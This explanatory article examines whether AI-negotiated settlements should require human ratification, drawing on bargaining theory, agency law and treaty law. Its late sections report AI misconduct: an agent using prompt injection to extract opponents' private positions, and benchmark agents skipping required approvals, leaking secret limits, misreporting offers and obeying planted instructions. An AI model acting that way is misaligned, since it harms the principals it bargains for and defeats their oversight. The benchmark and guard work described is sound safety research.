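# Requiring Human Ratification of Settlements Negotiated Between AI Systems

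## How a negotiated settlement becomes binding

Human ratification is a proposed rule for settlements negotiated between AI systems. When the systems acting for two firms or two states agree on terms, those terms would not be binding until a human on each side approved them. Supporters think this approval makes a settlement legitimate, and some add that it improves a side's bargaining position. Critics expect delay, promises that the negotiator cannot keep, and disputes that end in court or in war although both sides would have preferred a deal. Others would require approval for only some settlements. Clients, union members and legislatures have long had the final say on deals negotiated for them, and most of the evidence about the rule's effects comes from these cases.

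The *principal* is the person, firm or state that a negotiator acts for and that bears the result. A *negotiating agent* is an AI system that bargains for a principal. Its *mandate* is the set of instructions and limits the principal gives it before bargaining starts, such as to pay no more than 60 million dollars and to admit no fault. Negotiators have a *tentative agreement* when they accept terms that do not yet bind their principals. *Ratification*, also called human approval or sign-off, is the yes-or-no decision that people on the principal's side then make, and the settlement is not binding without it. The *approver*, who makes this decision, may be an executive, a board or a legislature. The principal keeps control through the mandate before anybody has seen the terms and through ratification afterward, and much of the debate is about how far a good mandate can replace ratification.

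### Two firms and a lawsuit

Suppose firm A sues firm B. Both expect a court to award A $50 million on average (for example, A might have an even chance of winning $100 million or nothing), and a trial would cost each side $15 million. The trial is the *no-agreement outcome*, meaning what happens if the two sides don't settle. In other disputes it might be a strike or a war. On average, A would gain $35 million from a trial (the award minus its costs), and B would lose $65 million (the award plus its costs).

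Those two figures are the firms' *reservation values*, the worst terms each prefers to the no-agreement outcome. Strictly, A is indifferent at exactly 35 and B at exactly 65. Any payment in between beats court for both, and all such payments together make up the *bargaining range*. It is 30 million wide, which is the sum of the two trial bills that a settlement saves. If B pays an amount *p*, A gains *p* − 35 compared with going to trial and B gains 65 − *p*, so the two gains always add up to 30. An equal division gives each side 15 and puts the payment at 50. (It matches the expected award only because the two firms' trial costs happen to be equal.)

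If A and B go to trial anyway, the result is a *breakdown*, meaning that bargaining ended without a settlement even though there were terms both preferred to the no-agreement outcome. The trial would not have been a breakdown if A's estimate of the award had exceeded B's by more than 30 million, because no payment would then have suited both.

### Bargaining, then a vote

Most discussion of approval starts from the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Two organisations send negotiators to reach an agreement, on the understanding that each organisation must endorse it. Putnam splits the process into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side separately discusses whether to ratify it. His main subject is diplomacy, but he meant the scheme to fit labour and management, party leaders forming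 a coalition, or a finance minister dealing with the International Monetary Fund.

Putnam uses "ratification" broadly. It covers a formal vote, but also cases where a deal fails without one, as when trade unions in an indebted country refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated. The proposal for AI negotiators needs the narrower sense, a definite decision by identifiable people.

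His one formal constraint on the second stage is that both sides must approve the identical text, so an amendment counts as a refusal. Suppose the negotiators settle on 50 million and B's board replies that it agrees, provided the figure is 45. A's board has approved 50, or is about to, but nobody at A has approved 45. The two firms have not consented to the same text, so B's reply is a refusal and a new offer. The new offer can still succeed, but only if A accepts it too, which reopens the first stage.

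An approver has to compare the agreement with having no agreement, not with the one they would have written. Putnam quotes the congresswoman Lynn Martin, who backed the 1986 US tax reform with misgivings because the choice was "between this bill and the death of tax reform". The choice is not always that stark, because an approver may vote no in the hope that the other side will come back with something better, and sometimes it does.

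Putnam uses *win-set* to mean all the tentative agreements that one side's approver would accept in such a vote. If A's board cares only about money and shares the estimate of the award, its win-set contains every payment above 35 million. On the same assumptions, B's contains every payment below 65 million, and the overlap is the bargaining range. Boards often care about other things too. B's board might reject any payment that came with a public admission of fault, or fear that a generous settlement would invite more lawsuits. Fewer terms could then pass a vote than if the board cared only about money, and the likely price would also change.

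Agreement requires the win-sets to overlap, and the smaller they are, the greater the risk that talks fail. Putnam illustrates this with the long negotiation between Britain and Argentina over the Falklands, or Malvinas, before the 1982 war. One side or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and he judged that war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap at all.

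He also distinguishes two ways an agreement can fail after negotiators reach it. *Voluntary defection* means breaking an agreement one could have kept, as when B's board approves the 50 million but B withholds it because it would rather keep the money. *Involuntary defection* means failing to deliver because one's own side refuses to approve the agreement, as when B's negotiator accepts 50 million in good faith and the board votes it down. Putnam's classic example of involuntary defection comes from the Kennedy Round of trade talks, where American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. The other side can find it hard to tell the two apart, since a negotiator who regrets a deal can blame the board.

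"Defection" is perhaps a harsh word for a failure to ratify when everyone knew from the start that the agreement still needed approval. Such failures also depend on some uncertainty. Putnam points out that negotiators who knew both win-sets exactly would never send an agreement to a vote it would lose.

Putnam grants that the two stages are less distinct in practice than in theory. Negotiators consult their own side before and during the talks. The prospect of a refusal can also end negotiations before any vote, as it did when the secret American and Iranian dealings over arms and hostages became public and collapsed. A count of failed votes would therefore miss many of the agreements that an approval requirement prevents, as well as those it improves before a vote.

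### Clients, union members and states

According to Putnam, John Dunlop, a former American labour secretary, remarked that two-sided negotiations usually take three agreements, "one across the table and one on each side of the table". The remark describes everyday practice.

A lawyer negotiating for A must leave the decision to settle to A. Rule 1.2(a) of the model rules of professional conduct, which American states adopt with local changes, reads in part, "A lawyer shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter" (American Bar Association, *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021). The lawyer must consult the client about means and may take steps that the representation implies. That sentence does not stop A's executives from deciding in advance to accept any offer above 45 million, which would move their decision from the ratification stage into the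 mandate.

Union contracts follow the same pattern, but a larger group approves the deal. The bargaining committee and the employer reach a tentative agreement, and the members vote on it as a whole. If a majority votes no, the committee resumes bargaining or the union strikes. In the United States, the ratification requirement usually comes from the union's own constitution rather than from statute, so it is a limit the members have placed on their own representatives.

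Treaties are the most formal case, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for them. Under Article 7, a state's representative normally produces "full powers", a document from the competent authority naming the person who may negotiate or sign. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need this document.

The states concerned decide what effect a signature has. Under article 12 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signature binds a state at once if the treaty says so, if the negotiating states agreed that it would, or if the representative's full powers or the negotiations show that the state intended it. Article 14 sets matching conditions for ratification and adds the case of a representative who signs expressly subject to it. A treaty signed subject to ratification is a tentative agreement. The Convention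 defines ratification as the later international act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound. Each state's constitution determines who must approve the treaty domestically first. In the United States, the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present have voted to consent.

Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A similar rule would be useful in the lawsuit, where B should not move its assets out of reach while A's board deliberates over 50 million dollars. A scheme for approving AI-negotiated settlements would need some equivalent, which would matter more the longer approvers take.

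Ratification has a second meaning in law. In agency law, the law of people who act on behalf of others, a principal ratifies by later adopting an act that the agent had no authority to perform. Suppose B's mandate stopped at 60 million and its negotiator signed for 62 on the firm's behalf. B could disown the deal, or it could adopt it and be in the same position as if it had authorised the signature. Article 8 of the Convention has a similar rule for treaties, under which an act by an unauthorised person has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The proposal about AI settlements concerns the other sense, in which the negotiator stays within the mandate and both sides know that the terms await a decision. Both senses could easily apply to the same AI settlement if an agent exceeds its mandate and its principal wants to keep the deal.

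### What AI negotiators do in late 2026

Firms already let AI agents make binding agreements, mainly with suppliers. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers over "tail-spend" contracts, the many small purchases that staff have no time to negotiate one by one (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). The shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone also use AI negotiators at scale to make binding agreements, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Firms' safeguards for such systems include fixed approval rules, databases for checking costs, and points at which a person must sign off.

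Liang and Xu deliberately left out those safeguards to see how AI models bargain without them. They ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer who knew the likely demand and a seller who did not had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time. Models in the weakest of three tiers accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent in the middle tier and none in the top tier.

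For the weak models, Liang and Xu propose an automatic profit check that needs no human. In A's case the equivalent would be a line of code that rejects any payment under 35 million. They also treat the prompt as the agent's mandate, and found that the degree of patience written into it accounted for 90 percent of the variation their design could explain in how the parties split the gain. The setting was stylised, so the percentages may not carry over to a real purchasing department, but the importance of the instructions probably does.

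An agent can also leak its mandate. Researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management ran a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the stronger entries used prompt injection, planting instructions in its messages to make opposing agents reveal their private positions. If A's agent revealed the 35 million figure, it could expect an offer of 36 million.

Some AI agents now sign contracts as well as negotiate them. In June 2026, ClawBank and Shodai announced that two AI agents, each with its own incorporated company, had negotiated a contract for a logo and signed it through an ordinary e-signature service. According to the companies' account, reported by the news outlet Unchained, ClawBank's founder told the agents only to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, and the agents settled the scope, price, deadline and acceptance terms. Both agents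 seem to have been ClawBank's own, so the deal is a better test of the paperwork than of bargaining between opposed interests.

A larger deal followed in November at a conference in Moscow, where an agent for the Russian fertiliser producer PhosAgro bought 100 tons of a chemical reagent from an Indian supplier's agent for over 30 million rupees, about 323,000 dollars, as Chugueva reported in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* (2026). The agents used a platform owned by Sber, Russia's largest bank. According to the bank, as ПРАЙМ reported in *ИИ-агенты из России и Индии провели трансграничную сделку на платформе "Сбера"* (2026), the buyer's agent asks for an offer and then agrees on price, quantity and delivery terms. The bank also says that each agent acts within the authority its company has granted, and that digital signatures show on whose behalf it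 agreed.

On Sber's platform, each firm decides whether a person must also approve a deal. Users of its companion tool for building agents specify when an agent must get a person's approval for an action, according to Псковское агентство информации's *Сбер научил ИИ-агентов договариваться и заключать сделки* (2026). More than 2,000 companies use that tool, though they are only now getting the function for closing deals.

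Consumers may be the next to use bargaining agents. Anthropic has already let its employees' agents trade personal belongings in an experiment called Project Deal. Before launching its own bargaining agents, it has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of an agent that haggles over a second-hand bicycle without checking back with its owner.

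All of these are purchases, where a party that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. A party to a lawsuit can't switch to a different counterparty, and there seems to be no public report of firms settling a contested lawsuit through AI agents on both sides.

In diplomacy, AI assists human negotiators. Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of the Russian president, said in November 2026 that AI helps in preparing for talks. АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) quotes him as saying that one can ask it to draft a possible agreement and then ask how the draft might better reflect the Russian position. The organisers of the AI Negotiation Forum likewise surveyed practitioners that autumn about how the technology is changing the work of negotiators, mediators and diplomats. In 2025, researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research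 institute, described a hypothetical scenario in which AI agents of rival states act on each other, with attacking and defending cyber agents driving each other to escalate.

No interstate settlement negotiated by AI agents is on public record. If two states tried it, the Vienna Convention would bring a human into the process early, because articles 2 and 7 refer to a "person" who represents the state and holds its full powers. But article 11 lets states express consent by any means they agree on, so two governments that wanted their AI agents to conclude a treaty could argue that article 11 permits it.

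## The case for human approval: authority and accountability

The law may well allow two firms, or even two governments, to let AI agents make binding commitments for them. Supporters of human approval think they should not do so. In their view, a commitment is legitimate only if someone with the right to make it has seen and accepted the terms, and that person must answer for the decision if it turns out badly.

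### Who wants a person to approve

Some of the support for human approval comes from researchers who study AI bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three. Players held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, so swaps could leave everyone better off. AI models then played from the same starting positions. At the middle of three difficulty levels, people captured 59 percent of the possible gains and agents running the model GPT-4o captured 62 percent. The model bargained differently from people, even though these totals suggest it is a fair substitute for them. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, while the model often gave more chips than it asked for, and other copies of the model readily accepted.

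The researchers suggest letting AI agents bargain with help from planning software, then having humans check that the final decisions fit the social context. The experiment included no human review, so this proposal is untested. It is also slightly at odds with their main result, because if very different ways of bargaining can produce similar totals, a reviewer who sees only the final terms may miss the difference.

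Lawyers have a more practical reason to favor human approval. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, advise companies that provide AI shopping agents to let customers review and correct a transaction before it becomes final. A customer who then lets the purchase stand has arguably adopted it, which makes it harder to disown later. The law firm Proskauer, in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, expects most developers to require a user's approval before a purchase for similar reasons, but warns that this safeguard could weaken as users come to trust their tools and want speed.

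In September, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and wants its models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A negotiating agent that followed this rule would come back without a deal if it could only close one by bypassing the person who has to approve it. The draft is meant to guide models from 2027, so it describes what Microsoft intends, not how current agents behave.

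### The argument from authority

None of these supporters is writing about lawsuits or treaties. Extended to them, the argument has four steps:

1. A settlement binds people.
2. Binding people requires their authority, or that of someone entitled to decide for them.
3. A mandate cannot foresee every term that bargaining may produce.
4. So someone entitled to decide must see the final terms before they bind.

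Most people affected by a settlement never vote on it. If firm B pays firm A 50 million dollars, B's shareholders bear the cost, but B's board approves the payment. Because the board's authority is itself delegated, a critic can ask why the board may not delegate in turn to software. The usual reply is that directors owe legal duties to the firm and can lose their seats or face a lawsuit. An AI agent is not a legal person, as Proskauer points out, so it cannot be liable. This reply makes the case for human approval depend on accountability as well as consent.

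The claim about mandates is the most open to attack, because people often authorise things in advance. In the next part of *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Greenwood and Stern treat a well-defined scope of authority, set at the outset, as what lets an agent's actions bind its user. If A's board has told its agent to accept any payment above 45 million dollars, and only the payment is left to negotiate, the board has already approved 50 million, and a second vote adds little except a chance to change its mind.

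Real settlements include terms besides price. Suppose A's agent gets 52 million, and in exchange A gives up all claims, known or unknown, against B and its subsidiaries. A's board had never considered that A might one day have a patent dispute with one of those subsidiaries. The price is well within the agent's mandate, but nobody entitled to give up the patent claim has decided to do so. The board could have forbidden such releases only if it had thought of them first.

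A better answer is to tell the agent to stop and ask whenever a term falls outside a list. That would cover the patent claim and spare the board a vote on every routine deal, but it relies on the agent's judgement, since the agent has to recognise that a broad release matters. Consumer tools run into the same difficulty. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to book a holiday for under 3,000 dollars, which approves a budget but not every choice the agent makes. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard, records the terms an agent accepts before it buys and halts riskier choices until a person approves.

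So the argument shows that a human must decide on terms the mandate left open, but not that a human must approve every settlement. Proposals to review only some deals rest on the same reasoning. In the argument's favour, clients already keep this right when human lawyers negotiate for them, even though a lawyer is a much better guide than a mandate's wording to what the client would want. The American rule that a lawyer must abide by the client's decision on settlement would make little sense if good instructions were always enough.

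### Is the approver free to refuse?

An approver's consent may not be worth much if refusal means a trial or a war. B's board, for example, can either pay 50 million dollars or go to court and lose 65 million on average, so it arguably has no real choice.

A defender might reply that this argument would rule out almost every contract, because parties nearly always choose between the terms and something worse. On this view, the test is whether the other side had a right to threaten the alternative. A is entitled to sue, so B's payment is voluntary, even if the choice is hard. Similarly, article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty that one side procured by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. A parliament's vote does not make a surrender treaty legitimate when an aggressor's army is approaching the capital. Approval therefore adds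 least in some of the disputes with the highest stakes.

A yes-or-no vote also gives the board limited control even when nobody is making threats. If A's agent bargains badly and returns with 36 million, just above A's reservation value, the board does better to accept than to go to court, although a better agent might have got 50 million. The vote protects the board from a settlement worse than a trial, but not from a poor one, unless the board can credibly send the agent back for more. Where money is the only issue, the automatic check that Liang and Xu propose would also protect the board from a settlement worse than a trial. The case for a human approver therefore has to rest mainly on terms that are hard to value in money, such as an admission of fault, a promise about future conduct or a transfer of territory.

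### Whom an AI agent's agreement binds

Under American law, a contract can bind the parties even if no person has seen its terms. The main statute is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The commissioners explain in their official comment that the necessary human intention comes from programming and using the machine.

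The Act covers business, commercial and governmental dealings between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, so a settlement between A and B probably falls under it, though a treaty does not. If the firms say nothing about approval, their agents can commit them without it, contrary to the proposed rule. The firms can still adopt the rule themselves by each telling the other that no terms bind until its board has voted. The agents can then reach only a tentative agreement.

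Telling the other side about the limit matters a good deal. Agency law distinguishes *actual authority*, which is what the principal has allowed its agent to do, from *apparent authority*, which is what the principal's own words or conduct lead the other side reasonably to believe it has allowed. In the earlier case, B's mandate stopped at 60 million dollars and its agent signed for 62 million, so the agent had no actual authority. But if B's lawyers had written to A that the agent could settle the case, B would probably owe the money. If A had known that B's board must approve, it could not reasonably have believed that the agent's signature was enough. Announcing the approval rule therefore protects B and spares A from guessing what B's agent may do.

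That analysis treats the software as if it were a human representative. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the standard American restatement of agency law, rejects that comparison in a 2026 article, arguing that agentic AI is a tool of the person who uses it and not an agent in the legal sense. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, welcomes the article and concludes that the software's ability to operate independently makes no legal difference. On this view B might be in a worse position, because the 62 million would be B's own act and B would have to plead mistake.

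A plea of mistake would probably fail. As Stern and Greenwood summarise the rule, a party that alone made a mistake must show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption, materially disadvantaged that party, and was not a risk that party bore. It must also show either that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A had no reason to think 62 million was an error, since it is less than the 65 million that B expected to lose at trial. If the agent had signed for 620 million, A should have noticed.

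Section 10 of the Act covers errors, and lawyers interpret it differently. Stern and Greenwood take it to let users reverse a purchase if their agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error. Under the commissioners' narrower reading, it covers a mistake by an individual dealing with the other side's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website. If the electronic agent itself errs, the ordinary law of mistake applies, unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure. The rule for shoppers would not help two firms bargaining through AI agents, because no individual would have entered the terms.

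The exception for security procedures may be more useful to them. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors in transmission and only one follows it, that party can escape an erroneous record that the other would have caught by following it too. Proskauer gives human confirmation of a transaction as an example of such a procedure. So a firm might be able to escape a garbled settlement, but only if it carried out the human check it had agreed to.

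The Act's wording has not changed since 1999, but the software is very different. The commissioners foresaw that agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly, which courts have only begun to do. In 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the person who directs an AI agent to enter a password-protected website is responsible for the access, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). The case concerned access, not contracts, but the court's reasoning fits the idea that the software is its user's tool. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that writes influential summaries of the law, is drafting principles on civil liability for AI. The law professor David Hoffman observes, in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce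 Is Coming* (2026), that courts have usually adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time.

Supporters of approval argue that this body of law determines who pays but not whether anybody agreed. Opponents can fairly reply that commerce has relied on such contracts for decades, and that a firm that chooses to use an agent has agreed to the results. Their argument seems right for routine purchases, where a bad contract costs little, but it is less convincing for a settlement that ends a firm's right to sue or commits a state for a generation.

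### Does a signature make anyone accountable?

Even if the firm is liable with or without a signature, requiring one identifies a person who made the decision and has to explain it to shareholders, voters or a judge. Without a signature, an executive can say that the agent chose the terms, the developer can point to the executive's instructions, and nobody may be able to reconstruct what happened. AAA-ICDR, a leading arbitration body, asks in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* what happens when no one can explain what an agent agreed to, or on whose authority. Banks already have a similar problem. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

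A signature can also shift blame onto someone who had little control. Stern and Greenwood justify letting customers review a purchase by saying that it lowers the provider's risk, since a customer who fails to correct an error has arguably accepted it. A manager who signs 200 AI-negotiated settlements a week would be in much the same position, answerable for all of them but having understood few. The people who chose the agent and wrote its instructions could then use the manager's signature to avoid blame.

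Greenwood and Stern share some of this doubt. In the same series where they recommend review, they call the human in the loop a "well-intentioned speed bump" and note that many users barely skim the terms they accept. They would keep human oversight for now, particularly for high-value or complex transactions, but want agents to eventually work with little of it.

Defenders of human approval can best reply by being stricter about what counts as approval. An approver should have the full text and enough time to read it, be able to refuse without being punished, and have to give reasons to someone. A board that minutes its discussion of a 50 million dollar settlement could meet this standard, as could a legislature that votes in public, but an "approve" button on a manager's phone does not. Whether approvers who have the time and the text judge well is a separate, empirical question. The stricter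 standard also costs more, and the cost grows with every settlement that needs it.

Accountability can also begin before the final vote. The executive who writes an agent's mandate can sign it and answer for giving the agent too much freedom. This would be enough for outcomes the executive could have foreseen. The patent claim is again the hard case, because the executive would be answering for a choice that no human made.

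### A test of whether agents keep their duties

If AI agents reliably stayed inside their mandates and asked when they should, the case for a further human check would be weaker. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether they do. Its benchmark has 1,764 scenarios, which combine 252 situations, such as a refund dispute, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle, with seven tactics from the other side, including a low opening offer, false urgency and instructions hidden in a message. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,435 of these scenarios.

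Each agent acted for a simulated person under a mandate with two thresholds. For instance, an agent seeking a refund might be allowed to accept 200 dollars or more on its own, have to ask about offers between 145 and 200, and be barred from accepting less than 145. In 28 percent of situations, the agent also needed permission to share certain documents. A program played the person, approving any offer at or above the current limit and giving a fixed answer for each document. Asking used only one of the agent's ten turns. In 30 percent of situations, the person tightened the limit partway through. In 10 percent of scenarios, no acceptable deal existed, so the right result was to walk away.

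Liu counted an episode as a faithful success if the agent reached a deal within its mandate, or correctly reached none, without breaching any of three duties drawn from agency law. The duties were loyalty (never accept less than the limit), obedience to its authority (ask when required) and confidentiality. The models succeeded in 6 to 75 percent of episodes. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92 percent, though Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were generated. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48 percent involved at least one breach, ranging from 18 percent for the best model to 96 percent for the worst.

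The models skipped a required approval in 2 to 23 percent of episodes, either by accepting an offer they should have asked about or by sharing a protected document without permission. These percentages include episodes in which the agent never needed to ask, so the rate when permission was required must be higher. Even the model with the most faithful successes skipped approval in 10 percent of episodes.

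An approver could catch some of these failures. After a person tightened the limit, 15 percent of the agreements fell below it, mostly because they satisfied only the old one, and anyone comparing the terms with the current limit would have noticed. But approval checks the terms and does little about how the agent got them, so other failures would go unnoticed. In one episode, an agent told a telecoms company that its client would settle at or above 145 dollars, which was the client's secret limit, and the deal closed at exactly 145. An approver would see an acceptable offer and not know that the agent had given up the chance of a better one by revealing the limit. Models revealed the limit in 2 to 80 percent of episodes.

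The approver may also be looking at the wrong terms. Some models asked for approval of an amount the other side had not offered. One model did this in up to 27 percent of episodes, and the others in at most 7 percent. A board that relies on its own agent's summary could vote for a settlement the other side never offered. The board should see the text that both sides have accepted.

The results are stronger evidence for checking agents than for having a human do the checking. The person in the benchmark was a program that compared offers with a number, and a firm could run that program itself. None of the scenarios has anything like the forgotten patent claim, where human judgement would matter most. The disputes were also small and artificial, and Liu did not test the leading commercial models, so the percentages are probably too high for the best agents of late 2026. But they are high enough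 that it is unwise to assume an agent will ask just because its instructions tell it to.

If an agent skips the approval step, its principal may still have to honour the deal under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The other side can try to make this happen. Models followed instructions planted in the counterparty's messages in 5 to 57 percent of the episodes that contained them, and some of those instructions told the agent to accept an offer it should have asked about. Liu had more success with a guard written in ordinary code, which blocked binding steps that lacked permission. On the one model tested, it removed nearly all unauthorised agreements, though it could not stop the model from revealing secrets. A and B could do the equivalent by giving neither agent the means to sign and telling each other whose signature counts.

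## The case for human approval: bargaining power

Once firm B knows that firm A's negotiator can't bind A without the board's approval, B has to consider what the board will accept. If the board is hard to please, B may have to pay more than the negotiator alone would have settled for, so ratification could bring A money as well as control over the settlement.

This argument is in tension with the one about authority. A board that cares about legitimacy should approve any settlement that serves the firm, but to gain bargaining power it has to look ready to refuse some of those settlements. B may not believe the board would refuse them unless it really would.

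### The power of tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the argument in the 1950s. Suppose A and B both know that the bargaining range runs from 35 to 65 million dollars. B would pay 60 rather than go to trial, A would accept 40, and each knows this about the other. At any figure in the range, at least one of them would still concede more to save the deal, so the range alone doesn't determine where they settle. Schelling looked to tactics to explain the outcome, above all giving up one's own freedom to concede. If A makes itself unable to accept less than 55, and B can see that, B has to choose between paying 55 and losing 65 on average at trial.

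In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling describes how negotiators can gain bargaining power by limiting their own freedom to concede. He put it as a paradox: "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

An approval requirement is one way for negotiators to limit what they can concede. Schelling's example was the American executive branch, negotiating within limits that Congress has written into law. If Congress won't meet again in time to change the law, the foreign side can see that the limit is firm. He also warned that a negotiator may commit to demanding more than the other side can concede, which leads to stalemate. Researchers later gave the name *Schelling conjecture* to the claim that such limits help a negotiator.

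Putnam restated this argument in terms of win-sets, the sets of deals that each side would ratify. The larger a negotiator's win-set appears to be, the further the other side can push, so a small one can be an advantage. He imagines two sides dividing a fixed sum. If one of them starts to require a larger majority for approval, the terms it likes least can no longer pass, and the deal moves in its favour. If it then requires unanimity, the win-sets may no longer overlap, which would make a deal impossible.

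In Putnam's version, leaders who are strong at home should do worse abroad, because diplomats for an entrenched dictatorship can't easily claim that domestic opposition rules out a concession. A weak government can. In the talks over Trieste in 1954, the Italian government warned that it could lose the election unless it got something, and the British negotiator recalled that this card "almost always took a trick". Putnam suggests that, if the only question is how to divide the gain, a country might do best to send a clerk. An AI agent with no power to sign is rather like that clerk. But diplomats often refuse to negotiate with someone of lower rank, and B could likewise insist on dealing with a person at A who has authority to settle.

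### What a tougher board is worth

Measuring what an approver adds requires a prediction of where A and B would settle without one. The usual choice is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which picks the payment *x* that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, here (*x* − 35)(65 − *x*). That product equals 225 − (*x* − 50)², so it is largest at 50, the equal division. John Nash derived the rule in 1950 from a few conditions that a reasonable division should meet, such as treating identical sides alike. Ariel Rubinstein later reached essentially the same division by working out what two rational players would do if they took turns making offers and lost something by delaying. Researchers now compare AI negotiators against both results, as in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026).

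Now suppose that A's board sets a minimum payment and B's board sets a maximum, and that the negotiators choose, from the payments both boards would approve, the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Gains are relative to a trial, and all figures are in millions of dollars.

| A's board refuses less than | B's board refuses more than | Payment | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
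| 35 | 65 | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| 45 | 65 | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| 55 | 65 | 55 | 20 | 10 |
| 64 | 65 | 64 | 29 | 1 |
| 55 | 60 | 55 | 20 | 10 |
| 55 | 50 | no deal | 0 | 0 |

A minimum of 45 million changes nothing, because 50 million still passes. A minimum of 55 million rules out 50 million, and since the product shrinks as the payment rises further, the negotiators settle on 55 million. A gains 5 million at B's expense. If B's board also refuses to pay more than 50 million, no payment satisfies both boards, and the firms go to court and spend a combined 30 million that a settlement would have saved.

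A minimum of 45 might still have an effect in practice. The result that it has none depends on one of Nash's conditions, that removing options nobody would have chosen makes no difference. Real negotiators might instead settle at the midpoint of whatever range the boards leave them. A minimum of 45 would then move the payment to 55, halfway between 45 and 65, and a minimum of 55 would move it to 60. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, criticises an influential model of domestic constraints for relying on the Nash solution, which in that setting leaves out a compromise he would expect.

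Under either rule, ratification gives A's negotiator leverage only if A's board is harder to satisfy than the negotiator and B believes that it is. A board might refuse 50 million when a trial is worth only 35 million. It may reasonably fear that a low settlement would encourage other companies to wrong it, or it may be too optimistic about the trial. But a board that cares only about the money in this case would accept 36 million rather than go to trial. B can work that out, so such a board's formal right to refuse doesn't strengthen A's position.

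The best approver for A is certain to accept the deal on the table and to refuse anything slightly worse. Putnam calls a win-set with this sharp edge "kinky". Before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, President Jimmy Carter needed to persuade German chancellor Helmut Schmidt that Congress would not accept an immediate end to American controls on oil prices but that a later date was possible. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn, then explained his political problems to Schmidt at length in person. Schmidt was convinced, and in April 1979 Carter decided to phase out the controls by October 1981.

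Toughness can be hard to undo, though. A union that holds a strike vote to show its resolve may find that its members then reject a reasonable compromise. Toughness can also benefit the approver more than the negotiator. Koenig and Slapin (2004), writing on parliaments and European integration, cite an earlier result that a hawkish legislature helps a more moderate government only while the legislature is not too hawkish. If the two are too far apart, the outcome comes closer to what the legislature wants. A demanding board therefore helps A's shareholders only if it wants what they want.

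### Boards that send offers back

A board that would take 36 million on the last day might still refuse it on the first, hoping for a better offer. Putnam mentions such tactics in a footnote but leaves them out of his theory. Humphreys builds a model around them in *Strategic Ratification*.

In his model, two negotiators take turns making offers. When they agree, an approver votes on the terms. If the approver refuses, the other negotiator makes an offer in the next round, and everyone loses something from the delay. All three prefer any agreement to none. Most earlier models gave such an approver no influence, because they treated every vote as a choice between the terms and no agreement. Here a refusal leads to another offer, so the approver can hold out for better terms.

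How much the approver can win depends on patience. Suppose both negotiators value a gain one round from now at 90 percent of the same gain today. If B's negotiator makes the first offer, then under Rubinstein's theory A gets about 47 percent of the 30 million at stake, for a payment of about 49 million. Now add a board at A that shares in A's gain and values a gain one round from now at 98 percent. By Humphreys's formula, B must offer A about 83 percent, and the payment rises to about 60 million, as if B were bargaining directly with the board. The board never refuses an offer, because B anticipates its response and makes an acceptable offer at once. If the board is no more patient than A's negotiator, its vote does not change the settlement.

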